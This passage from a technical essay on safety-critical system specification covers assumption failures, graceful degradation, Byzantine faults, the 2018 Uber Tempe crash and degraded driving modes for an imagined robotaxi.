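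Engineers could instead weaken the assumption until it almost never fails. If B is infinite, the following car treats every lead car as though it were standing still, and the gap grows from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. If cars are five metres long, the lane holds about a third fewer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this as incompatible with normal traffic and want regulators to settle the values. An extra clause would disrupt traffic far less, because it changes nothing until the assumption fails.

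The basic rule also assumes that cars never travel backwards, although a lead car might roll down a hill or reverse into a parking space. RSS has a separate rule for cars moving towards each other, which requires both to brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, analyses the two situations separately because it assumes that a car must stop and change gear before it changes direction. This assumption fails if a lorry hits a car head-on and pushes it backwards. The gap is small, but someone checking the braking figures would have no reason to look for it.

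### Pairing weaker assumptions with weaker guarantees

Designers of distributed systems, in which several computers provide one service, have the same problem. They typically assume that no more than a certain number of computers will fail at once. When more fail, the system departs from its specification and may become completely unavailable, according to *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007). The paper argues that designers should also specify meaningful behaviour for that case.

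*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) describes a systematic way to state assumptions and what happens when they fail, called a relaxation lattice. The designer lists the constraints that the system relies on and gives a specification for each combination of them. The more constraints hold, the stricter the specification. The program must show its preferred behaviour when all of them hold, but when some fail, the specification also permits behaviour that is undesirable but tolerable.

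For example, a taxi firm might keep its list of requests on several computers. The firm relies on two constraints: the computers send each other new requests, and they notify each other when a driver takes one.

| Computers share new requests | Computers share which are taken | What the firm still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Each caller gets one taxi, in order of calling |
| Yes | No | Callers are in the right order, but two taxis may turn up for one of them |
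| No | Yes | Nobody gets two taxis, but a later caller may get one first |
| No | No | Both problems can occur, but taxis go only to people who called |

An ordinary "if … then" specification would contain only the first row. The last row is weak, but it still forbids sending taxis to people who never asked for one. Neither of the two middle rows is weaker than the other, which is why this is a lattice and not a simple ranking.

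Herlihy and Wing apply the method to computer crashes, to reading a value too soon after another program has written it, to conflicts over locked items and to security breaches. One drawback is that each added constraint doubles the number of combinations, so ten constraints give 1,024, although many of those could share a specification. To change its behaviour deliberately, the system also needs a way to recognise which constraints still hold. It may never return to its original behaviour. Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2019) consider programs that can't do so after a fault, and aim to bring them to an acceptable state from which they behave in a similar but reduced way.

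With robust synthesis, engineers don't have to write a specification for every combination. Synthesis means building a controller automatically from a specification, and robust synthesis also limits the damage when assumptions fail. Georgescu and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, by Bloem and colleagues, engineers assign a penalty to each broken assumption and each broken guarantee. The controller's total penalty must stay below k times the environment's. If k is 2 and the environment's penalty is 3, the controller's must be less than 6. In the second, by Ehlers and Topcu, the controller must withstand glitches up to a set length, with at least a set number of normal steps between them. This might suit a camera that drops three frames and then works for the next twenty, but not one that fails for good.

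A limit on the total penalty doesn't determine which guarantee the controller breaks. If stopping slightly beyond a line and hitting a pedestrian both carry a penalty of 1, the controller treats them as equally bad. The engineers have to express their priorities through the penalties, where a reviewer may find them hard to see.

They can also rank the rules openly, so that when two conflict, the program breaks the lower one. In the previous section's junction example, an officer's signal overrides a traffic light. Such a ranking is easy to read and argue about. But a strict ranking ignores amounts, so the smallest gain under a high rule outweighs any loss under a lower one. If "avoid every collision" always comes before "let ambulances through", a car may block an ambulance to avoid a tiny risk of scraping a bumper. Georgescu and colleagues add that an industrial specification may have so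 many guarantees that the people responsible don't know enough about the details to rank them.

### Learning a weaker specification

Georgescu and colleagues propose a method that automatically looks for weaker versions of a specification after an assumption has been violated. It works on GR(1) (Generalised Reactivity of rank 1) specifications, which are written in a restricted form of temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A tool takes the assumptions and guarantees and either builds a controller or reports that none exists. The restriction lets tools do this in polynomial time, whereas with unrestricted temporal logic the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

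One example is an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two components may use a shared connection on a chip. Its specification has four guarantees. The first two are that each component eventually gets access when it requests it. The third is that the components never have access at the same time, and the fourth is that neither has access while the arbiter is locked. No arbiter could satisfy all four if the lock lasted forever, so the specification assumes that the arbiter is never locked.

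Suppose the arbiter then locks. An earlier repair method, by Buckworth and colleagues, removed the assumption, along with the guarantee that nobody gets access during a lock, so the new controller ignored locks. Georgescu and colleagues point out that the assumption was stronger than necessary. If the specification assumes only that every lock eventually ends, all four guarantees can stay, because a component can wait for the lock to end.

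Their program looks for changes like this in five stages:

1. It finds the assumptions that the observed events violated.
2. It weakens them by narrowing the circumstances in which they apply, allowing an alternative outcome, or replacing "now" with "eventually".
3. It checks whether a controller can still meet the original guarantees.
4. If not, it finds an example of environment behaviour that defeats every controller, weakens the guarantees that fail in that example, and checks again.
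5. It discards any solution that is worse than another, and merges the rest if a controller exists for the result.

The experiments compared this with a simpler method, which deletes the violated assumptions and then as few guarantees as possible. They used five small case studies, each with one sequence of events that violated an assumption.

| System | What violated the assumptions | Guarantees after deletion | Guarantees after learning | Specifications explored by learning |
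|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | The arbiter locked | One lost | All kept | 831 |
| Lift | All three call buttons were on together | All kept | All kept | 21 |
| Mine pump | Methane and high water occurred together | One lost, with a choice of two | All kept | 4,571 |
| One traffic light | A car stayed put on green with police present | One lost | All kept | 12 |
| Two traffic lights | Waiting cars disappeared on red during an emergency | All kept | All kept | 21 |

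The learned specification was better in all five cases by the paper's criterion. That criterion ranks specifications with stronger guarantees higher, but when the guarantees are equal, it ranks the one with stronger *assumptions* higher. Engineers usually prefer weaker assumptions, since the same guarantees then cover more situations.

Georgescu and colleagues make this choice because little is known about the environment after a single surprise, and a large change to the assumptions may go in the wrong direction. In their example, either of two weaker assumptions would preserve every guarantee. But when they weaken the assumptions enough to cover both cases, using the strongest suitable GR(1) formula they could find, no controller exists. A program that commits too early to one of the two assumptions may therefore have to give up a guarantee later.

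That is a fair argument when the guarantees depend on the assumption. In the lift example they didn't, because the simpler method deleted "all three buttons are never on together" and kept every guarantee. The learned specification still assumes that all three buttons can be on only while the lift is at the first floor, which is where it happened to be in the recorded events. Passengers could break that assumption by pressing all three buttons while the lift is at the second floor. The arbiter's learned specification has a similar flaw, because it assumes that locks happen only when neither component is asking for access or using it.

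The single traffic light is a better result. Its specification assumed that a waiting car leaves on green, but the police had held one back. Deletion lost the guarantee that the road keeps clearing. Learning preserved it with a clause that a careful engineer might well have written: it adds an exception for when police are present and assumes that the car leaves eventually.

The method is also slow. The program explored thousands of candidates for the mine pump specification, which has only three true-or-false variables. It would certainly be too slow for a car that has to brake in half a second. According to the paper, the method can't yet repair a specification while a system is running, so engineers would have to predict failures and prepare the weaker versions in advance.

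### Choosing which guarantee to give up

The mine pump example shows why someone who understands the physical system has to check the result. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must stop when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the simpler method allows either the water rule or the methane rule to be dropped, and the logic provides no reason to prefer one over the other. Georgescu and colleagues write that someone who knows what the variables mean would keep the methane rule.

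They also suggest a compromise, worked out by hand, that runs the pump when the water is high *and* there is no methane. This keeps the pump off in explosive gas and still drains the mine at other times. The mine may flood if the methane persists, so a complete specification would probably also require an alarm and an evacuation.

The program found a different answer, which the authors present as a highlight because it keeps the original guarantees and nobody has to choose between them. It assumes that methane and high water never occur together *while the pump is running*. In the version used for the experiment, the pump has one time step to respond, and the learned rules include these two:

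- If the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step.
- If there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step, unless methane and high water are both present then.

Suppose methane and high water appear together. The controller reads the sensors before it sets the pump. If it leaves the pump off, the assumption still holds. If both readings then clear by the next step, the first rule requires the pump to be on and the second requires it to be off, so the controller cannot satisfy both. If it instead turns the pump on when the methane and high water appear, the assumption is false and the controller has no further obligations. The controller can therefore be sure of meeting this specification only by turning the pump on in explosive gas.

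So the repaired specification has the same logical gap as the original, and the controller has to use it. A reviewer comparing the lists of guarantees would see nothing missing. One way to catch the problem is to forbid assumptions that the controller's own actions can make false. Another is to ask what the controller would do in the situation that prompted the repair.

None of these methods helps with an assumption that nobody has stated. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the events that such planning usually covers "known unknowns". Designers know what kind of event to expect, such as a sensor failure or another car cutting in, but not when it will happen. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's guidance software on Ariane 5 carried over an assumption about the rocket's flight that was no longer true, and the software had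 no safe response when that assumption failed.

The mine pump specification also has an unstated assumption. Its variable "methane" is a sensor reading, so the specification is safe only if the reading matches the gas in the mine. If the sensor sticks at "no methane" while the water rises, the controller turns the pump on, as specified, and the mine may explode. Every written assumption has held, so no clause for a broken assumption applies. The learning program would find nothing to repair in the recorded readings either. To write a clause for a faulty sensor, someone must first add "the methane sensor is accurate" to the list of assumptions.

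## Covering failures that look impossible

Engineers who think of a failure, such as a methane sensor stuck at "no methane", may still leave it out of the specification because they don't believe it will happen. They may think it is too rare, would take two unrelated faults at once, depends on a state the program can't reach, or would require somebody to break a rule. These can be good reasons to spend less effort on the failure, but the specification should still define how the software responds to it.

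### Rare for one car, common in a fleet

In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, compares designers' experience with the reliability their systems need. Safety-critical systems usually have to fail less than once in 10 million to 1 billion hours. A typical designer halfway through a 40-year career has spent less than 5,000 hours working hands-on with real systems, and almost none of that time where the systems operate. Designers also see very few failed units, because about 90 per cent of failures are transient and leave nothing to send back, and repair shops fix or scrap most of the other units. So a designer's claim that a failure can't happen shows only that the designer hasn't seen it in those 5,000 hours.

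A fleet accumulates hours much faster. Waymo's recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 cars, according to Rivers. If each car drives for 12 hours a day, which is an assumption, the fleet's yearly total is

4,488 × 12 × 365 ≈ 19.7 million hours

A fault that occurs once in 10 million hours should then appear about twice a year. If the occurrences are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−1.97), or about 86 per cent. A designer has a 1 in 2,000 chance of encountering it in 5,000 hours. With every car on the road, the fleet accumulates 5,000 hours in 67 minutes.

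Testing before release doesn't close the gap. If a car runs for n hours without a fault, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault rate is below about 3/n. After 5,000 hours, that limit is about one fault in 1,700 hours. To rule out a rate above one fault in 10 million hours with the same confidence, they would need 30 million fault-free hours, which is about eighteen months of driving by the whole fleet.

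If the fleet has two faults a year and one in fifty hurts someone, the expected rate is one injury every 25 years, and a simple response may be enough. But engineers can make that judgement only if they have put the fault on the list. The calculation also assumes that faults are random, which is reasonable for hardware but not for design errors in software.

### Two faults at once

In the earlier fault tree example, a car's main brake and its backup each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If those failures are independent, some car in the fleet should lose both brakes in the same hour about once every five years, and many engineers would end their analysis there.

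That calculation assumes that somebody notices the first failure within the hour. A backup that sits idle can fail without any visible effect. If mechanics test it only every 500 hours, or about every six weeks, the dangerous sequence is that the backup fails and the main brake fails later in the same interval. The probability is roughly

½ × (500 / 10,000)² = 1 in 800

The fleet goes through about 39,000 such intervals a year, so the expected number of cars losing both brakes is nearly fifty a year. If every car tests its backup daily, that number drops to about one. The specification should therefore define how often the car tests its backup and what it does when the test fails. These figures also assume that the two brakes fail independently, which isn't true when a common cause disables both. In one of Driscoll's cases, a capacitor exploded and its fragments disabled the redundant equipment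 in two neighbouring trays.

### States the program can't reach

Suppose a car's software stores its current mode in three bits of memory. There are five modes and eight possible codes, which leaves 101, 110 and 111 unused. No sequence of commands can produce an unused code, but radiation or electrical noise can, by flipping a bit in memory.

| Mode | Code | First bit flips | Middle bit flips | Last bit flips |
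|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 000 | Emergency stop | Holding for an officer | Driving |
| Driving | 001 | *Unused* | Pulling over | Parked |
| Holding for an officer | 010 | *Unused* | Parked | Pulling over |
| Pulling over | 011 | *Unused* | Driving | Holding for an officer |
| Emergency stop | 100 | Parked | *Unused* | *Unused* |

A careful programmer adds a default clause, which tells the car to stop safely if the code is none of the five. Of the 15 possible single-bit flips, 5 produce an unused code and trigger the clause. The other 10 produce a valid code for the wrong mode. If the flips are equally likely, the clause catches only a third of them. It misses, for example, the flip from "emergency stop" to "parked", after which the software might unlock the doors of a moving car.

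Even that third may disappear before the car is built. A tool that turns a chip's description into circuitry may remove the logic for states that no input can reach, to make the chip smaller. Similarly, a compiler that can show a variable takes only five values may delete the default clause as dead code.

The tools are working correctly within their model, in which memory changes only when the program changes it. An engineer could prove that the optimised program is equivalent to the original, because the two differ only in states that the model excludes. To keep the recovery logic, engineers have to specify that those states matter. Many chip design tools have a "safe state machine" setting for this. In C, a programmer can declare the variable "volatile", which makes the compiler allow for changes from outside the program. Deliberately flipping bits in the finished system is a good way to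 check that the logic survived.

An error-detecting encoding catches the 10 flips that the default clause misses. The simplest adds a parity bit, chosen so that every valid code contains an even number of ones. The five codes become 0000, 0011, 0101, 0110 and 1001. Any single flip makes the number of ones odd, so all 20 possible single flips produce an unused code. Parity misses 18 of the 30 possible double flips, because they turn one valid code into another. With six bits, engineers can choose five codes that all differ from one another in at least three bits. The software can then either detect every double flip or correct every single flip.

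A parity check shows that the code is wrong but not which mode the car was in, so the specification still has to define a response. The check also needs protection from the optimiser, which could remove it because it never fails in the tool's model.

### Recovering from any state

Edsger Dijkstra proposed a more general requirement in "Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control" (1974). A system is self-stabilising if it reaches a legitimate state in a finite number of steps from *any* starting state, and then stays in legitimate states. Engineers don't need to list the faults that might have put it in a bad state, or argue about whether that state is reachable.

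Four machines in a ring, A to D, can illustrate his first example. Only one should have permission to act at a time. Each machine holds a number from 0 to 4 and can read the number of the machine before it, so A reads D's.

- A may act when its number equals D's. It then adds 1 to its own number, going from 4 back to 0.
- B, C and D may each act when their number differs from the previous machine's. They then copy that number.

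If a fault leaves the numbers at 3, 1, 4, 1, then B, C and D all have permission. If B acts first, the numbers become 3, 3, 4, 1. If C acts next, they become 3, 3, 3, 1, and only D has permission. D copies the 3, A moves on to 4, and from then on a single permission travels round the ring. The machines recover without detecting that anything went wrong. Other orders can take longer, but Dijkstra's rules always restore a single permission.

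The property allows any behaviour during recovery, and a car can hit something in that time. It guarantees recovery only if the faults stop for long enough and the program's instructions are intact.

Car software can use a version of the idea by recalculating the car's mode many times a second from measurements such as speed and brake pressure. If a flipped bit marks a moving car as parked, the next speed reading corrects the error. An officer's instruction to stay stopped is harder to recover because, once a bus hides the officer, the instruction exists only in the car's memory and no sensor reading can restore it. A specification should require the car to store several copies of such an instruction. If the copies disagree, a car at the stop line should stay there and ask for help.

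### Faults that look different to different components

Engineers often protect against a faulty component by having several computers compare results and outvote the one that disagrees. This works if the healthy computers receive the same data. Driscoll defines a Byzantine fault as one that presents different symptoms to different observers. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors.

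On 13 May 2008, NASA was fueling a Space Shuttle for mission STS-124 when one of its four control computers began to disagree with the others. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, a second computer did the same three seconds later, and the remaining two disagreed during troubleshooting. All four computers were working properly, but a diode, a part that lets current flow one way, had cracked all the way through in a separate box that sent them data. The crack made the diode act as a capacitor, which weakened some of the signals. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so some read a bit that others missed, and more of the computers fell out of agreement as the crack widened.

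An analyst carrying out an FMEA would list ways a diode can fail, but would hardly think to include "becomes a capacitor". The Shuttle's developers had anticipated that the computers might receive different data and had written software to handle it, but that software was wrong. NASA notes that four computers would have been enough to tolerate such a fault if the algorithms had been right.

A correct method needs an extra step in which each computer sends the others a report of what it received, and then all of them apply the same rule to the full set of reports. If three computers read a message and one missed it, all four now hold the same list, "read, read, read, missed", and reach the same decision. A faulty computer might send different reports to different computers, so in general, tolerating one such fault takes at least four computers, unless the messages carry signatures that nobody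 can forge.

Bit flips can cause Byzantine faults too. In other experiments NASA describes, researchers irradiated a chip for TTP/C, a network intended for cars that steer and brake electronically. Some flips corrupted the chip's clock, so it sent messages slightly too early or too late. When a message came early, chips with slightly fast clocks accepted it, those with slower clocks rejected it, and the two groups stopped communicating. Under TTP/C's rules, the chips in the smaller group then shut down. But sometimes the faulty chip was in the larger group, or rejoined after a failure, and kept splitting the network until the whole system failed. Later versions added parity checks, among other protections.

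These faults also occur in service. All three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei on 14 June 2020, and the aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes the shutdown to the Byzantine problem. Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, complains that the recommended fixes made a repeat less likely without dealing with the underlying problem, and adds that this was not the first such failure among these A330 components. His complaint is fair if nobody can say how much less likely the fixes make a repeat. A lower probability might have been enough if the engineers had been able to quantify it.

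### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

Specifications also leave out events that happen only when somebody breaks a rule. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using to test its experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, which broke state law. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

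| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
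| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; the system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The pause ends; an alert sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator turns the wheel |

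The system detected the woman early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, the only evidence that she was crossing the road, and treated her as a new object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along it, and that anything classified as "other" would stay where it was.

Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the system didn't treat crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept detecting the person and classifying them as a pedestrian.

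The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected one, it delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator to the delay. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed gently. It wasn't designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

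A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows which of these rules mattered most. When the pause began, the SUV was about 22 metres from the woman. Without the pause, but with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. When the system first classified her as a bicycle, the SUV was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within its original limits. If it had predicted her path then, it could have avoided hitting her.

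The NTSB found no sensor or system failures during the trip. The software was correct in the sense that it followed its design. The investigators gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

That night, two people each broke a rule that Uber's design depended on, and neither violation was unlikely. The operator, who was the human backup, had spent 34 per cent of that journey's time in motion looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Uber's vehicles had covered the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company trained operators for such pedestrians but hadn't given its software an equivalent instruction.

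Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard without delay even if a crash is unavoidable. In the company's simulation of the same events, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers hazards like the one at Tempe, where the equipment works but its intended behaviour is inadequate, while ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Developers following ISO 21448 look for insufficiencies, such as unreliable classification of people pushing bicycles, and for the conditions under which these lead to dangerous behaviour. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would include an operator watching a phone.

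ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For a known hazardous scenario, developers can write a test, then improve the design or narrow the operational design domain until the risk is acceptable. They can't write a test for a scenario they don't know about, so they search for such scenarios, for example by driving long distances on varied roads or by combining conditions at random in simulation. The standard doesn't require developers to prove that they have found every hazardous scenario, which would be impossible, but they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the vehicles in use.

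The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method for judging how much a sample has missed, can help a little with that argument. If testers record 2,000 unusual events, of which 30 are the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 30/2,000, or 1.5 per cent. This holds only if future driving resembles the tests, and it does not measure how dangerous the new kind will be.

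At Tempe, people crossing away from crosswalks were a known hazard. The training course already included this hazard, but the specification did not yet deal with it, so searching more widely for unknown hazards would have been the wrong remedy.

### Specifying by lost capability

An obvious objection is that the list of possible failures never ends. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. Each new rule can also conflict with the others. Twenty rules form 190 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a team can't examine every pair closely. These conflicts can be dangerous. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones partly because they wrongly prioritise avoiding other hazards.

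The best approach is to specify what the system must do when it loses a capability, whatever the cause. Mud, low sun, a cracked lens and a cut cable can all leave a car unable to see more than 30 metres ahead, and in each case it should drive slowly enough to stop within 30 metres. The possible causes are too many to list, but a car needs only a few capabilities: sensing what is around it, knowing where it is, steering, braking, and keeping its power and computers running. Some 25 years before the Shuttle's cracked diode, a technician fitted the wrong resistors to one of the Shuttle's data connections in a laboratory, and its four computers disagreed, two against two. A requirement that the computers must agree even when they receive different data covers both faults without mentioning diodes or resistors.

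The specification also needs one response for anything the system doesn't recognise. NASA's requirements for crewed spacecraft similarly call for a way to counter hazardous behaviour by the software itself during flight. Uber's system had a category for unrecognised objects but treated them as stationary. A more cautious rule would treat an unknown object beside the SUV's path as able to enter it, and would slow the SUV until its sensors had ruled that out.

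This approach fails when the system doesn't detect that it has lost anything. A bit flip that produces another valid code doesn't trigger a default clause, and a system that mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle with high confidence doesn't use its rule for unknown objects. The other explanation in Waymo's construction-zone filing is a failure to recognise the zone. Recognising a hazard may not be enough either. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a lane on a higher-speed road that might be too flooded to cross, and slow down without stopping.

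A sensitive catch-all also produces false alarms, which were Uber's stated reason for the one-second pause. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 10,000 hours and wrongly detects one every 10 hours. It would brake hard a thousand times unnecessarily for every time it needed to, and some of those stops would cause rear-end collisions. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where false alarms are easier to avoid and less dangerous.

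Sometimes the cause matters as well. Ice and a leaking brake line can reduce a car's braking by the same amount at first. On ice, the car can continue slowly, and the vehicles behind it will have trouble stopping too. With a leak, its brakes may be gone within a minute, so it should stop while they still work. A specification based on capabilities therefore has to include how fast each capability is getting worse, and the car may need to identify the cause to estimate that.

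## Defining degraded modes of operation

A degraded mode is a way of operating with reduced capability after something has failed, such as a self-driving car slowing down because its sensors have lost range. In graceful degradation, a system loses function in planned steps, each still safe, instead of all at once. The specification has to define those steps, including how the software detects that it should take one and when it may go back.

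### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-degraded designs

Engineers classify designs by what they do after a fault. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes definitions that Stolte and colleagues wrote for road vehicles. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it remains safe. A fail-degraded system remains safe while performing its function less well. A fail-unsafe system can't remain safe after the fault. Engineers also call a system fail-operational if it continues at full performance, which usually requires spare components. Each label applies to a particular fault, so a flight computer system might be fail-operational after losing one computer and fail-degraded after losing two.

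The right choice depends mostly on whether the system can stop without causing harm. A train usually can, because the signals keep other trains out of its section of track. Railways therefore use brakes that come on by themselves when they lose air pressure. (A train on fire in a tunnel is an exception, and should normally keep going until it is outside.)

An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its controls lose functions in steps that leave the pilot able to fly. After certain failures, the computers on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners switch from "normal law", which prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which has fewer protections. After further failures they switch to "direct law", in which the control surfaces simply follow the pilot's stick.

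After a failure, a car can sometimes stop at once with little harm, as on a quiet street. On a motorway, it may have to drive for another minute to reach a suitable place to stop, so it needs to be at least fail-degraded for that long. Making the car fail-degraded is cheaper than making it fail-operational, because a backup sensor or brake only has to be good enough for a short, slow drive.

### A table of modes

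Engineers can write the degraded modes as a table with one row for each lost capability. This example is for an imaginary robotaxi whose sensors normally reach at least 150 metres ahead.

| Lost capability | What still works | Permitted speed and roads | Trigger | Time limit | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long sight (60 to 150 m left) | Nearer sensing, brakes, steering | 20 m/s; no motorways | Range below 150 m | End of trip | Range above 170 m for a minute |
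| Medium sight (20 to 60 m left) | Close sensing, brakes, steering | 10.8 m/s; city streets only | Range below 60 m | 10 minutes | Range above 70 m for a minute, then the row above applies |
| One of two brake circuits | The other circuit | 10 m/s; only to the nearest suitable stopping place | Pressure drops in one circuit | 2 minutes | A mechanic repairs and tests it |
| Exact position | Sensing, brakes, steering | 10 m/s; current road only | Map and sensors disagree for a second | 5 minutes | They agree for 30 seconds |
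| Contact with remote assistance | Everything on the car | Normal speed; no known obstructions ahead | No reply for 10 seconds | End of trip | Steady contact for a minute |

The specification also needs a rule for moving between modes, because a car that is already on a motorway when the distance it can see shortens has to leave at the next exit. If the car can see less than 20 metres, it stops.

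The "what still works" column is easy to fill in carelessly. A failing power supply that has disabled the long-range sensor may also power the brakes, so the software should test the remaining equipment instead of assuming that it works.

Time limits matter because a degraded car often has no backup left. If the remaining brake circuit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour, the risk is 1 in 300,000 over two minutes but 1 in 1,000 over a ten-hour shift. An operator may want to finish the shift if the car still runs well after the first failure, and the time limit prevents this.

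### Working out a speed limit

The speeds in the first two rows come from a requirement that the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the car's speed, t is its reaction time, a is its braking and d is the sensing range. Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², a range of 60 metres allows a maximum speed of 20 m/s, because the car travels 10 metres while reacting and 50 while braking. On a slippery road that halves the braking, every limit is lower.

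| Sensing range | Limit when braking at 4 m/s² | Limit when braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 32.7 m/s (118 km/h) | 23.5 m/s (85 km/h) |
| 60 m | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) |
| 20 m | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) | 8 m/s (29 km/h) |

When two rows apply at once, the software has to recalculate the speed limit from both measurements. A programmer might reasonably use the lower of the two limits, but that can be unsafe. In fog that limits sight to 60 metres, the car may drive at 20 m/s. On a slippery road with 150 metres of sight, it may drive at 23.5 m/s. If the same fog covers a slippery road, a car driving at 20 m/s needs 110 metres to stop but has only 60 metres of sight, so it would hit a stationary object at about 14 m/s. The recalculated limit is 14.5 m/s.

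The formula has other conditions that belong in the specification:

- The range has to be the distance at which the sensors reliably detect the hardest object that the car must avoid, such as a dark tyre lying in the road. They will detect a lorry much further away.
- The object has to be stationary. If a car comes the other way on a single-track road, both cars have to stop within the same 60 metres. With 30 metres each, the limit is 13.6 m/s.
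- The car has to be at the permitted speed already. If its long-range sensor suddenly fails at 32.7 m/s, slowing to 20 takes 3.7 seconds and 100 metres. The sensor had already covered that stretch of road, so the software should keep its last readings, but they won't include a deer that runs out a second later.

The table's steps are too coarse for speed. A car with 149 metres of sight could safely drive at 32.6 m/s, but the first row limits it to 20 m/s. It would be better to vary the speed limit smoothly with the range and keep the steps for decisions that can't vary smoothly, such as whether to leave the motorway.

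### Triggers, false alarms and repeated switching

A runtime monitor watches the running system and triggers a degraded mode, a fallback or a backup. If a car's monitor misses a real loss of capability, the car continues too fast. If it raises a false alarm, the car slows or stops for no reason. Making the monitor more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, unless the engineers also give it better information.

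Waiting for several readings is one way to get that information. Suppose a monitor checks the sensing range ten times a second, and one reading in a thousand is wrongly short. If a single short reading triggers the mode, the car has a false alarm about every 100 seconds. If the monitor needs three in a row, and the errors are independent, the car has a false alarm about once in three years of continuous driving. But it also reacts a fifth of a second later, and at top speed it travels 6.5 metres in that time. Even with three readings, a fleet the size of Waymo's, with each car driving 12 hours a day, would have about two false alarms a day.

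The weakest assumption in that calculation is that readings fail independently. Spray from a lorry can spoil twenty readings in a row, and a rule about consecutive readings will not filter them out. A second sensor of a different type helps more. The monitor can also fail, so the software should treat a missing signal from it as an alarm.

Another problem arises when a measurement hovers around the threshold. In patchy fog, the sensing range might vary between 145 and 155 metres. With a single threshold at 150, the car would change mode every few seconds, repeatedly braking and speeding up in front of the traffic behind it. Brettin and colleagues mention the same problem for a system whose limit is a network delay of 250 milliseconds or a humidity of 90 per cent, but leave its analysis to future work.

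The usual remedy is to use separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode, as a thermostat does. In the table, the car enters the first degraded mode as soon as its range drops below 150 metres, but doesn't leave until the range has stayed above 170 metres for a minute. In the patchy fog, it would enter the degraded mode once and stay in it. It makes sense for leaving to be slower than entering, because leaving by mistake can kill someone, whereas the usual result of entering by mistake is a delay.

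The gap between the thresholds can also be too wide. If an ageing sensor's range never exceeds 165 metres, a car that enters the degraded mode can never leave it. A sensor with an intermittent fault can meet any return condition between failures, so after, say, three alarms in an hour, the car should stay in the degraded mode until somebody has inspected it.

### The dependability cage

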